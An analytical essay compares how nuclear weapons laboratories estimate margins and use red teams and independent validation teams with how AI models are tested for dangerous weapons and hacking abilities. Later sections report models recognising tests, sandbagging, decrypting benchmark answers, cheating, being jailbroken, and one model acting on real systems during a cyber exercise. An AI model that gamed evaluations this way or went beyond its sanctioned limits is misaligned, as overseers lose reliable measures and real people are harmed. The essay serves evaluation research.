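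A change that improves a warhead's performance can make it less safe. More plutonium in the primary can increase its yield and so raise the margin for driving the secondary, but it can also make a nuclear explosion more likely if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point. Designers who looked only at the first margin would think they had improved the warhead and miss the added risk.

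In 2007 the laboratories could not yet see such trade-offs through QMU alone. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* found that the design laboratories had formally applied the method to only one measure for each warhead, the yield of the primary compared with what the secondary needed, and had not applied it to safety. Experts examined many other matters in the annual assessment, but without explicitly comparing margin and uncertainty in the same way.

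### Two kinds of 90%

Even a correct probability can mislead people who do not know what kind of uncertainty it reflects. The committee illustrated this with two hypothetical scenarios. In Scenario A, scientists understand the physics very well, but manufacturing is uneven, and 10% of the devices will fail. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about the properties of a material. They think there is a 90% chance that all the devices will work and a 10% chance that all will fail.

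In both scenarios, a device picked at random has a 90% chance of working. The difference appears when somebody relies on more than one. In Scenario A, the chance that at least one of two devices works is

1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99, or 99%.

In Scenario B it is still 90%, because if the first device fails, so will the second. With 100 devices, a commander in Scenario A can be almost certain that at least 80 will work. In Scenario B, either all 100 will work or none will.

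The two scenarios also need different remedies. In Scenario A, the laboratory can tighten its manufacturing, reject bad devices or keep some spares. None of this helps in Scenario B, where scientists have to learn more about the material or redesign the device so that the answer no longer matters. A single full test would settle the question in Scenario B but would reveal very little in Scenario A. The end of nuclear testing therefore did the most damage to knowledge of faults that every warhead of a type might share, such as the misjudged ageing of the W45.

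Real warheads have both kinds of uncertainty, and U can combine them in one number. The committee recommended that the laboratories consider reporting them separately, as analysts of nuclear power stations do. In Scenario A, they would report near certainty that 90% of the devices work. In Scenario B, they would report a 90% probability that all of them work and a 10% probability that none do. The military would then know whether keeping more warheads could protect it against failures.

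### What QMU has achieved, and what it can miss

QMU has been most useful for finding the weakest known point in a design and deciding what to do about it. The W88 warhead has a small margin in its primary because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight. A QMU analysis led Los Alamos to make two design changes that it expected to increase the margin. QMU also helped the laboratory close a nine-year investigation of a possible fault.

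Eardley and colleagues heard detailed briefings on several weapons. For most of the failures the laboratories had studied, M/U was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratory responded with a design change that would raise it considerably but slightly lower the ratio of another part. This is good evidence that the method affects the laboratories' decisions.

But analysts can only calculate a ratio for a failure that somebody has thought of. Raboin calls an unrecognised way of failing the most serious of the unknowns, because it means the analysts are studying the wrong problem. Goodwin and Juzaitis expected "a major stockpile 'surprise' every few years", and relied on outside reviewers and red teams to make the watch list as complete as possible. Eardley and colleagues were less worried, because they thought designers understood nearly everything about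 the weapons at least qualitatively. They also thought too much concern about unknown problems would rule out every approach except new nuclear tests, but accepted that the risk could grow as experienced designers retired.

A large margin also does not protect against bad workmanship. Diegert and colleagues report that when components from the stockpile failed Sandia's tests, the cause was usually a mistake in production or assembly, and almost never too small a margin. A high ratio shows that the design should work if the factory built it correctly, but only inspection can show whether the factory did.

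### What someone without a clearance can check

The definitions and formulas of QMU are public, as are several critical reviews. A reader without a clearance can learn from them that U had two meanings in 2007, that the laboratories had applied the method to only one gate per warhead, and that the codes contained four knobs. Reviewers disclosed these important weaknesses without revealing how to build a bomb. The laboratories and their reviewers have told the public far more about how they judge a warhead than Anthropic and NNSA have about how they test Claude.

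But a reader can't check any of the values, because V, T and U for a real warhead are secret, and so are the watch lists. The National Research Council's committee put its examples and its list of gates in a classified annex. If the laboratories announced that every warhead had a ratio above 3, an outsider could ask which definition of U they had used and how many gates they had included, but could not tell whether the true uncertainty was twice their estimate. An error of that size could turn a comfortable ratio into a worrying one, as the invented example shows.

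A security clearance is only of limited help to outside reviewers. The committee thought that an outside body could review how the laboratories did the work, but could not carry out its own analysis of their results, because most of the necessary expertise is inside the laboratories. For a fully independent calculation, the committee looked to the other design laboratory.

Eardley and colleagues proposed a different kind of evidence, which the public could check more easily. They argued that a member of Congress who has to rely on experts needs to know how often those experts have been wrong. NASA, for example, once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, but the real rate was between one and two in 100. Eardley and colleagues suggested that the weapons laboratories' record could be measured by counting the nuclear tests that surprised their planners, either with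 an unexpected yield or with a nuclear yield when none was expected. They guessed from informal conversations that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, had been surprises.

The 2% figure looks much better than the record in the 1987 dispute, in which about a quarter of the warhead designs had a problem that only testing revealed. Both can be true because the laboratories tested most designs several times, and a single surprise was enough to count a design among those with a problem. But the 2% is a guess based on insiders' memories. Eardley and colleagues recommended that a historian from outside the laboratories make a careful count and that the government publish the result. The historian would need access to secret files, but the published fraction would reveal nothing about any particular warhead. It would give the public a measure of the experts' judgement, on which every value of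 M and U depends.

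## Whether a safety margin can be calculated for an AI model

A warhead's primary has to exceed a threshold, whereas an AI model has to stay below one. Evaluators who wanted to borrow QMU would therefore turn the subtraction round. If V is the best estimate of a model's dangerous ability, and T is the best estimate of the level at which that ability becomes unacceptable, the margin is

M = T − V.

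The uncertainty U is still the sum of how far each estimate could be wrong in the unsafe direction, which now means that the true V could be higher than estimated and the true T lower. Anthropic and NNSA have not published either number for nuclear knowledge, so the following example is invented.

### A margin that shrinks without any change to the model

Suppose that cleared experts score models out of 100 on a classified test of weapon-building knowledge. They judge that a model would seriously help a weapons programme at a score of 70, give or take 15. The model they are testing scores 40, give or take 10. The margin is 30 and the uncertainty is 25, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 1.2. In the worst case the experts find credible, the model's true ability is 50 and the threshold for serious help is 55, so the model is still 5 points below the threshold.

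A second team then spends longer on elicitation. It gives the model reference works and a calculator, collects many answers to each question and keeps the best. The same model now scores 55. If the uncertainty is still 25, the margin has halved to 15 and M/U has fallen to 0.6. In the worst credible case, the model is now 10 points above the threshold.

The new score lies outside the first team's range of 30 to 50. That team treated its error as equally likely in either direction, but weak elicitation nearly always makes the score too low, as when a tester writes poor prompts, runs out of time or leaves out a useful tool. If the first team had allowed for an upward error of 20, its ratio would have been 30/35, or about 0.9, and it would have known from the start that it could not support the claim.

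### What the model can do

Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI abilities, cites a 2024 result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR found that performance on certain multi-step agent tasks differed much more between elicitation methods than between model versions. The result is two years old and covers only some tasks, so it gives no figure to put into U. But it means a score is hard to interpret unless the testers describe how they obtained it.

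The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's promise to match the resources of likely attackers by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen material), linking several copies together and adding whatever tools help most. The reviewers gave this 75% rather than full marks, partly because the developer did not specify what resources it assumed attackers would have. This assumption is crucial for nuclear weapons, because a government that stole a model's weights could fine-tune the model on its own secret reports. NNSA could imitate this with American secrets, but the result would presumably be a classified model containing far more weapons information than the one the developer planned to sell.

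Outside testers usually have much less time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who get days rather than weeks, and who can often only put questions to a model and read its answers. The British evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Safeguards can also hide what a model knows, so testers need a version that does not refuse requests.

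Even people with plenty of time fail to get the most out of a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems and access to several frontier models. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. A trial with ordinary volunteers may therefore understate what a more practised attacker would gain.

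Abilities can also change soon after a test. AISI measures hacking ability partly on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 about a month after launch. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

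These figures also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

A hacker knows when an attack has worked and can keep trying, so the relevant V is close to the model's best performance. But somebody who asks for a weapon design may get one good answer among nine bad ones and be unable to tell which it is. Before they can interpret V, evaluators therefore have to decide how many attempts to allow and whether the attacker could recognise a success.

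Anthropic acknowledged the problem of weak elicitation when it published a set of unclassified weapons tests in September 2026. In one test, models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and had 12 launches to improve it, without internet access, ready-made solutions or human help. A motivated person would have many more resources and much more help, so Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". A floor is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a claim that it is safe needs a ceiling on V, which is much harder to establish. The best practical sign of a ceiling would be that several teams had tried hard to raise the score and it had stopped rising.

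### Where danger begins

T is harder to measure, because it depends on people as well as on the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience could use an equipped biology laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use frontier models, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the rest had only the internet.

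Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

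Models of the same generation looked far more useful in tests done on a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. If T is a score on a test like these, the laboratory trial suggests that, at least for beginners, T was higher than the models of mid-2025 could reach, but it cannot show how much higher.

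*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presented an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. Many people had attributed the disappointing result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. The analysis showed that the models had also frequently given wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments to use, and that newer models gave more accurate advice. A low V therefore explains part of what looked like a high threshold, and the 2025 result is poor grounds for reassurance about the models of late 2026.

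There may also be no sharp threshold. QMU suits warheads because their performance drops suddenly at a threshold. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, people with AI got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, although they did not finish more often. If help from a model raises the risk gradually, T is the amount of extra risk that somebody has decided to accept, and experiments alone cannot determine what that amount should be.

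In practice, developers set thresholds by judgement, as Anthropic did for its biology trials. These thresholds can work well as triggers for precautions. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But thresholds set this way work less well in a margin calculation, because every ratio changes when the developer moves the threshold.

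Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers try to build a nuclear weapon, so the best guide to T is probably NNSA's knowledge of where real programmes got stuck, which is secret. The 15-point uncertainty about T in the invented example seems too small.

### Checking a public test against a secret one

The weapons laboratories trust a simulation partly because it reproduces the results of old nuclear tests. An unclassified proxy test needs a similar check. Its scores can support a claim about classified knowledge only if someone has shown, across a range of models, that these scores track those on the classified test.

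*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates how dangerous a model is by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability to answer harmless ones. The paper warns that this may overestimate the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions. An overestimate is the safer mistake, but the same method could underestimate the danger of a model trained on a lot of text about weapons.

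Anthropic's September tests show how much the choice of proxy matters. The models had to steer drones and work out where 6,000 photographs were taken, using only what the pictures showed. The table gives each model's median error in distance and the share of 540 simulated launches in which its software steered the drone into the vehicle.

| Model | Median error on photographs | Drone launches that hit |
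|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 1.6% |

The same two models scored lowest on both tests, so the scores are somewhat correlated. But the order of the top three differs, and a release decision is most likely to concern a model near the top. Using photograph scores to predict drone software scores would have placed Opus 5 well behind the two Mythos models, but it scored ahead of them. Anthropic compared its models with each other and, for the photographs, with expert players of a geography game. It published no comparison with a classified test.

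OpenAI has come closer to the check that is needed, though for a different purpose. Outsiders cannot see its users' private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. The researchers took about 100,000 conversations that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the rates with those in OpenAI's private data, and published only the statistics.

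The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. If the public data suggested that a model misbehaved in 0.1% of conversations, the real figure could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. This is accurate enough to separate common faults from very rare ones, which differed in frequency by a factor of thousands, but not to decide whether a model was just above or just below a limit. A proxy that has passed a check on one kind of task can also fail badly on another. For six categories linked to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, because the old conversations contained hardly any work of that kind.

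Cleared staff at NNSA could run a similar study of nuclear knowledge. They would give perhaps 20 models of very different ability both the classified test and an unclassified one, under the same conditions. Open-weight models would be convenient because staff can run them inside a secure facility without asking a developer. NNSA would then publish the correlation between the two tests' scores, the number of models and the usual size of the prediction errors, but not the classified test's questions or scores.

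A high correlation can still leave a large error. If the classified scores have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation is r, a prediction from the proxy has a typical error of

s × √(1 − r²).

With a standard deviation of 20 points, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Correlation | Typical error | Range that covers 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 15 points | ±30 points |
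| 0.90 | 9 points | ±17 points |
| 0.98 | 4 points | ±8 points |

At a correlation of 0.65, the error could use up the whole 30-point margin in the invented example, even without the uncertainty about T. The correlation itself would also be uncertain with only twenty models. If it were measured at 0.90, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.96.

The choice of models matters as much as their number. Newer and larger models do better at almost everything, so even scores on a test of tax law might correlate well with scores on a test of bomb-making. NNSA would need to include models that break this pattern, such as one fine-tuned on nuclear engineering and another trained without texts on the subject. If the proxy still predicted their classified scores, it would be measuring more than general intelligence.

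An attacker would learn almost nothing from a correlation coefficient, but more from a formula for converting public scores into classified ones, because the formula would show roughly where the government thinks danger begins. The larger risk is that developers would start training models to do badly on the public test, so that public scores would no longer predict classified ones. NNSA could reduce this risk by keeping the unclassified questions private too, as NIST does in its AITE programme, and by repeating the study regularly.

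### Models that recognise a test

A score is a poor estimate of V if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and it has become common. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have concluded that it was, and the test measured how it behaves rather than what it knows about weapons. Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, which went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

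It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes the results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. Surprisingly, the models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

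Eight days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an apparently conflicting result. Adding one line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative and tested only one such line because of the cost of the runs. The two results may be compatible, because the line hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that it was a test.

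Both experiments concern behaviour, but the greater worry for a safety margin is that a model hides an ability by sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's position in December 2025, which was that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers made models more aware of being evaluated, and the models then underperformed on purpose more often. On programming tasks, however, the models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. Nuclear questions that ask for an explanation may be easier to fail convincingly than tasks that end in a working program.

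Awareness of being tested can also raise a model's score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of web searching, then found and decrypted the answers. Secrecy partly protects a classified test from this, because its answers should not be on the internet. But a model would probably find it quite easy to guess the purpose of a long series of expert questions about warheads. If Hsu and Arnesen are right that the purpose is what matters, this is a serious weakness.

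Developers could measure the effect of evaluation awareness and include it in U. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that suppressing a model's awareness increased its covert harmful behaviour and that strengthening it reduced that behaviour. Evaluators could similarly run a test of ability with awareness suppressed and with awareness strengthened, and treat the difference as a rough measure of how far V might be wrong. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how far this had changed the results, or in which direction.

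*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers can confirm a measure of evaluation awareness only with data from real use. Developers have plenty of data from ordinary conversations, but few if any confirmed examples of someone building a nuclear weapon with a model's help.

### How far the comparison with warheads holds

AI models change much faster than warheads, and evaluators have no equivalent of the known physics of an explosion. No theory predicts from a model's size and training whether it can solve a particular weapons problem, so evaluators cannot vary a simulation's inputs to see how much V might change. The closest thing they have to an archive of nuclear tests is a set of scores from earlier models, and the newest model usually differs most from those earlier models.

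Copies of a model also share their faults, as in the scenario in which either all the devices work or none do. If testers overlooked a way to get weapons knowledge out of the model, it will work on every copy, and the first person to find it can tell everyone else. Until the weights are public, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can at least correct all the copies at once, which no weapons laboratory can do with its warheads.

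AI evaluators nevertheless have a great advantage over the weapons laboratories, because they can repeat many tests cheaply. Anthropic ran 540 simulated launches for each of five models. For hacking, evaluators can even run something close to a full test, in which the model attacks a whole network from start to finish. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. A thousand attempts with the same success rate would narrow that range to about 27% to 33%.

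More runs reduce only the errors that come from chance. If the testers left out a useful tool, or the model held back every time, all the runs will share the same error. The number of launches can also overstate the precision of the result. In the drone test, each model improved its software over a series of 12 launches, so the 540 launches came from only 45 separate attempts. Cheap computing helps even less with T, because T depends on how people use the model. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions to observe nine people completing the core tasks.

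A realistic test can also do real damage. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer provides internet access by default in these tests. This makes the tests safer but removes a tool that a real attacker would have, so the measured V may again be too low.

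## Independent teams checking the same secret evidence

Repeating a test does not reveal a mistake that every run shares. To find one, somebody else has to redo the work from the same evidence. A stranger may do this unasked if the evidence is public, but someone with a clearance has to arrange it if the evidence is secret. The weapons laboratories have organised second teams to do this since the 1990s, and US law now requires some of them.

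### Red teams and dual validation teams

The law followed a warning about complacency from a group of experts appointed by Congress, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the US Nuclear Stockpile (2002). The panel thought the yearly check on the warheads was too narrow, since it covered only whether any technical problem required an immediate return to nuclear testing. When somebody raised a possible fault, the panel wrote, the laboratories' culture "too often finds reasons why it should not, or cannot, assess the problem". It wanted each laboratory to have a red team that would ask what might fail, and the other design laboratory to review the work as well.

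Congress has required red teams since 2003. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, formerly section 2525 of title 50 and now section 6117 of title 10, requires each laboratory's red team to include experts from both of the other laboratories. This is stricter than the panel's proposal, which would have let a laboratory fill the team with its own staff and anyone else it chose, such as retired designers. The team reviews and challenges its laboratory's assessments and gives its findings to the laboratory's director.

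The same section allows but does not require NNSA to set up "dual validation teams" of experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. The teams may see all the data from inspections and past nuclear tests, and they must make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. This costs more than a red team, but it can expose a mistake that a reader of a well-argued report would accept.

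A red team answers to the person whose judgement it is checking, which is a weakness. Congress partly made up for this by setting rules for how the findings are reported. The director's yearly report must summarise and discuss what both kinds of team found. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must pass the report to the President unchanged, and the President must send it to Congress by 15 March. If the President does not, the directors must brief the defence committees themselves. Members of Congress can therefore learn that a red team disagreed with the director, although the director writes the summary they rely on. The whole submission is classified, so the public cannot see it.

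### Two teams on one warhead

The laboratories first tried a complete double check in 1996 and 1997, on the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles. According to the National Academies, one team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's California branch. Each team had to study the warhead's design, nuclear tests and inspection history, and decide independently whether the warhead still met the military's requirements.

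The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Systems Sustainment Programs* (1997) described the work in progress. Scientists recovered data from the warhead's development and checked three-dimensional computer models against them. They also carried out hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives compress a mock-up of the nuclear parts so violently that the metal flows like a liquid. The Navy's missile engineers and their contractors also took part.

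The Defense Department expected to apply the lessons to other warheads, but the laboratories switched to smaller, less formal reviews, which people found less cumbersome. Even the W76 check was not fully independent, because the two Sandia teams relied mainly on the same component specialists in Albuquerque. If those specialists had misjudged a part, both teams could have repeated the mistake.

In 2008 the directors of the design laboratories and NNSA brought back the double check in a lighter form, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP). Congress later authorised and funded it, and its teams are the dual validation teams named in the statute. A team at one laboratory builds its own computer model of the other laboratory's warhead, runs the model with its own codes, compares the result with what the warhead is supposed to do, and reports directly to the other laboratory's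 director.

The check is valuable because the two laboratories' codes are different. In 2015 they still used different equations of state for plutonium, the formulas that describe how the metal responds to pressure and heat. A mistake in Los Alamos's formula would not automatically appear in Livermore's. If the two simulations agree, both laboratories trust the result more, and if they disagree, the scientists look for the reason.

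*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) sets out the yearly timetable at Los Alamos. Four Livermore teams assess Los Alamos's four weapons, the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. They show their preliminary findings to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and brief the director in August. The director also appoints a red team in February. It reads drafts, interviews staff and submits a written report in August. The director signs the annual letter by 30 September, but Livermore's written reports don't arrive until December, so the director has to rely on their August briefing for that year's letter.

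Wallace (2018), in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, confirmed from the director's side that both groups gave their briefings before the director signed the letter, and that nobody can change its specifics once it leaves Los Alamos. Briefing the director before the signature gives critics a real opportunity to change the director's mind. But the director also specifies which issues the Livermore teams examine, and those teams concentrate on nuclear performance. A director could avoid unwelcome findings by choosing issues unlikely to produce them, and it would then be up to the red team to notice.

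### Criticism in front of the customer

Current and former directors told the National Academies that INWAP works partly because nobody wins or loses. The findings go to one director, and no funding depends on them, so scientists can admit doubts.

The contest to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead had gone very differently. Los Alamos and Livermore each produced a design, and NNSA chose Livermore's in March 2007. Hafemeister, in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, calls it the more cautious design because the laboratories had tested it before, while the more creative Los Alamos design had never had a nuclear test. During the selection, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting with staff from NNSA and the Defense Department. This substantially improved both designs, but it also left deep resentment at the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that the National Academies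 still found in 2015. Congress made matters worse by cancelling the programme before anyone had built a prototype.

The National Academies recommended that competing scientists review each other's work, and have a chance to answer the criticism, before anybody presents the results to customers. This seems right, although the privacy that makes reviewers frank also prevents outsiders from seeing what they said.

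### What the National Academies found in 2015

Congress ordered the 2015 study and NNSA sponsored it. According to the National Academies, all the committee's members held security clearances and had some dealings with the laboratories. The committee met at all three laboratories, partly in classified settings. It sent its questions in advance, but each laboratory arranged the speakers. Senior managers from all three attended every meeting, so a young scientist who considered the reviews a formality was unlikely to say so.

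Each laboratory estimated that it took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year. About half were internal. At the two design laboratories, about a quarter included someone from outside the American nuclear weapons complex. These figures are rough because the laboratories counted differently and the reviews ranged from casual consultations to formal inquiries.

The number of reviews is weak evidence of what they catch. The National Academies acknowledged that few reviews had led to major changes of course. They said this was because the laboratories' teams usually get things right, and because much of the benefit comes during preparation, when designers recheck their own calculations and notice that something looks wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers were missing things. The committee looked for problems that reviews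 had missed and found no clear example, but without nuclear tests, a fault that every reviewer missed would probably still be unknown.

In the most telling success, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error by Sandia's staff that in-house reviews had missed. The error concerned a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a weapon, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how seriously ageing affects plutonium. Somebody with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted. The committee concluded that a group of only insiders may be too close to a technology to recognise its subtle weaknesses.

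Finding a fault does not guarantee that anyone will repair it. In some cases reviewers recommended a remedy and the Air Force or Navy did not adopt it, perhaps because of the cost or other priorities. In another case, the review's evidence was not solid enough to persuade a production team to spend money on a repair. Saying that independent experts reviewed a weapon therefore does not tell readers whether the faults they found were repaired. The same is true of an AI model, so a developer that cites a second team's review should also disclose whether the developer changed anything as a result.

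The committee judged the laboratories' peer review healthy overall, but found that it depended a good deal on habit. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules on when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do with the findings, except for the most important reviews. Sandia had recently written rules that called for outside experts, but it seldom invited any to component reviews.

Some observers also worried that the laboratories were becoming too alike, because staff and managers were moving between them and the Energy Department was encouraging the two design laboratories to share codes and ways of working. In their summary, the National Academies urged both to keep independent design teams with different methods. They also expected that within about a decade no staff would have first-hand experience of designing or testing a nuclear explosive. Designers at both laboratories now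 have to learn largely from the same archive of old tests, which could also lead them to the same wrong idea.

### How much a second team helps

A short calculation shows why this similarity matters. Suppose that each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose that 30% of each team's misses are common-cause errors, mistakes that the teams share because they use the same data, tools or assumptions. A shared cause then makes both teams miss the fault with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The other 70% of misses, which have a probability of 0.14 for each team, remain independent. The chance that both miss the fault is approximately

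0.06 + 0.14² ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

The shared errors have doubled the danger, although each team is exactly as good as before. Adding more teams hardly helps if they all share the same weakness:

| Number of teams | All miss the fault, no shared errors | All miss the fault, 30% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

In the last column, the risk cannot fall below 6%, however many teams there are. Halving the share of common-cause errors from 30% to 15% would lower the risk for two teams to 5.9%, slightly below the risk for five teams at 30%. Someone with money for a third team might reduce the risk more by spending it on different data and software for the second.

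The same numbers can be used to work out how much agreement between teams should reassure a reader. Suppose the teams never reject a sound weapon or AI model, and the reader initially puts the chance of a serious fault at 20%. If one team approves the system, that chance falls to about 5%. If a second team also approves it, the chance falls to 1% when the teams' errors are independent, but only to 2% when 30% of misses are shared.

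Nobody knows the real percentage for the weapons laboratories, but it was above zero, because in the 1960s Los Alamos and Livermore made the same mistake about the effects of ageing in seven warhead designs.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results in August.

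According to OpenAI (2025), the aim was to learn what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, not how often they would do so in real use. In one test, the researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 never revealed it. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in tests for scheming. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

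Anthropic also found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The outside results mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already found, which has some value, and a few of Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. The exercise was just as informative about the tests themselves. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude performed about as well as o3 once the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Two companies that used the same grading model would share such mistakes and might wrongly treat their agreement as confirmation.

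OpenAI also reported a weakness in its test of whether users can talk a model out of its instructions. Human red-teamers had developed the conversations by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to the others. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI expected because the attacks targeted its own models. Someone attacking Claude directly would look for Claude's weaknesses, so a rival's ready-made tests are a poor substitute for a team that develops new attacks on the model it is testing.

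The access was also very limited compared with INWAP. Livermore's experts can study the inspection and test data for a Los Alamos warhead and build their own model of it, while OpenAI used the same public interface to the Claude models as any paying customer. The models were already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results. Both companies were candid about such limits, and Anthropic's researchers called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

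None of the published tests used classified threat data. The exercise is a reasonable precedent for checking how models behave and how well their safeguards hold, which outsiders can largely examine anyway, but a weak one for checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon.

### Two governments, one model

Two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, are a better match for the two design laboratories. They can work with classified information, and neither sells a model. In late 2024, when both were still called AI safety institutes, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, on subjects including biology, hacking and software development, and they published joint reports.

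The institutes found that o1 was about as good at hacking as earlier models, except that it solved some additional cryptography problems. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes had limited time and presented their findings as preliminary, and they did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

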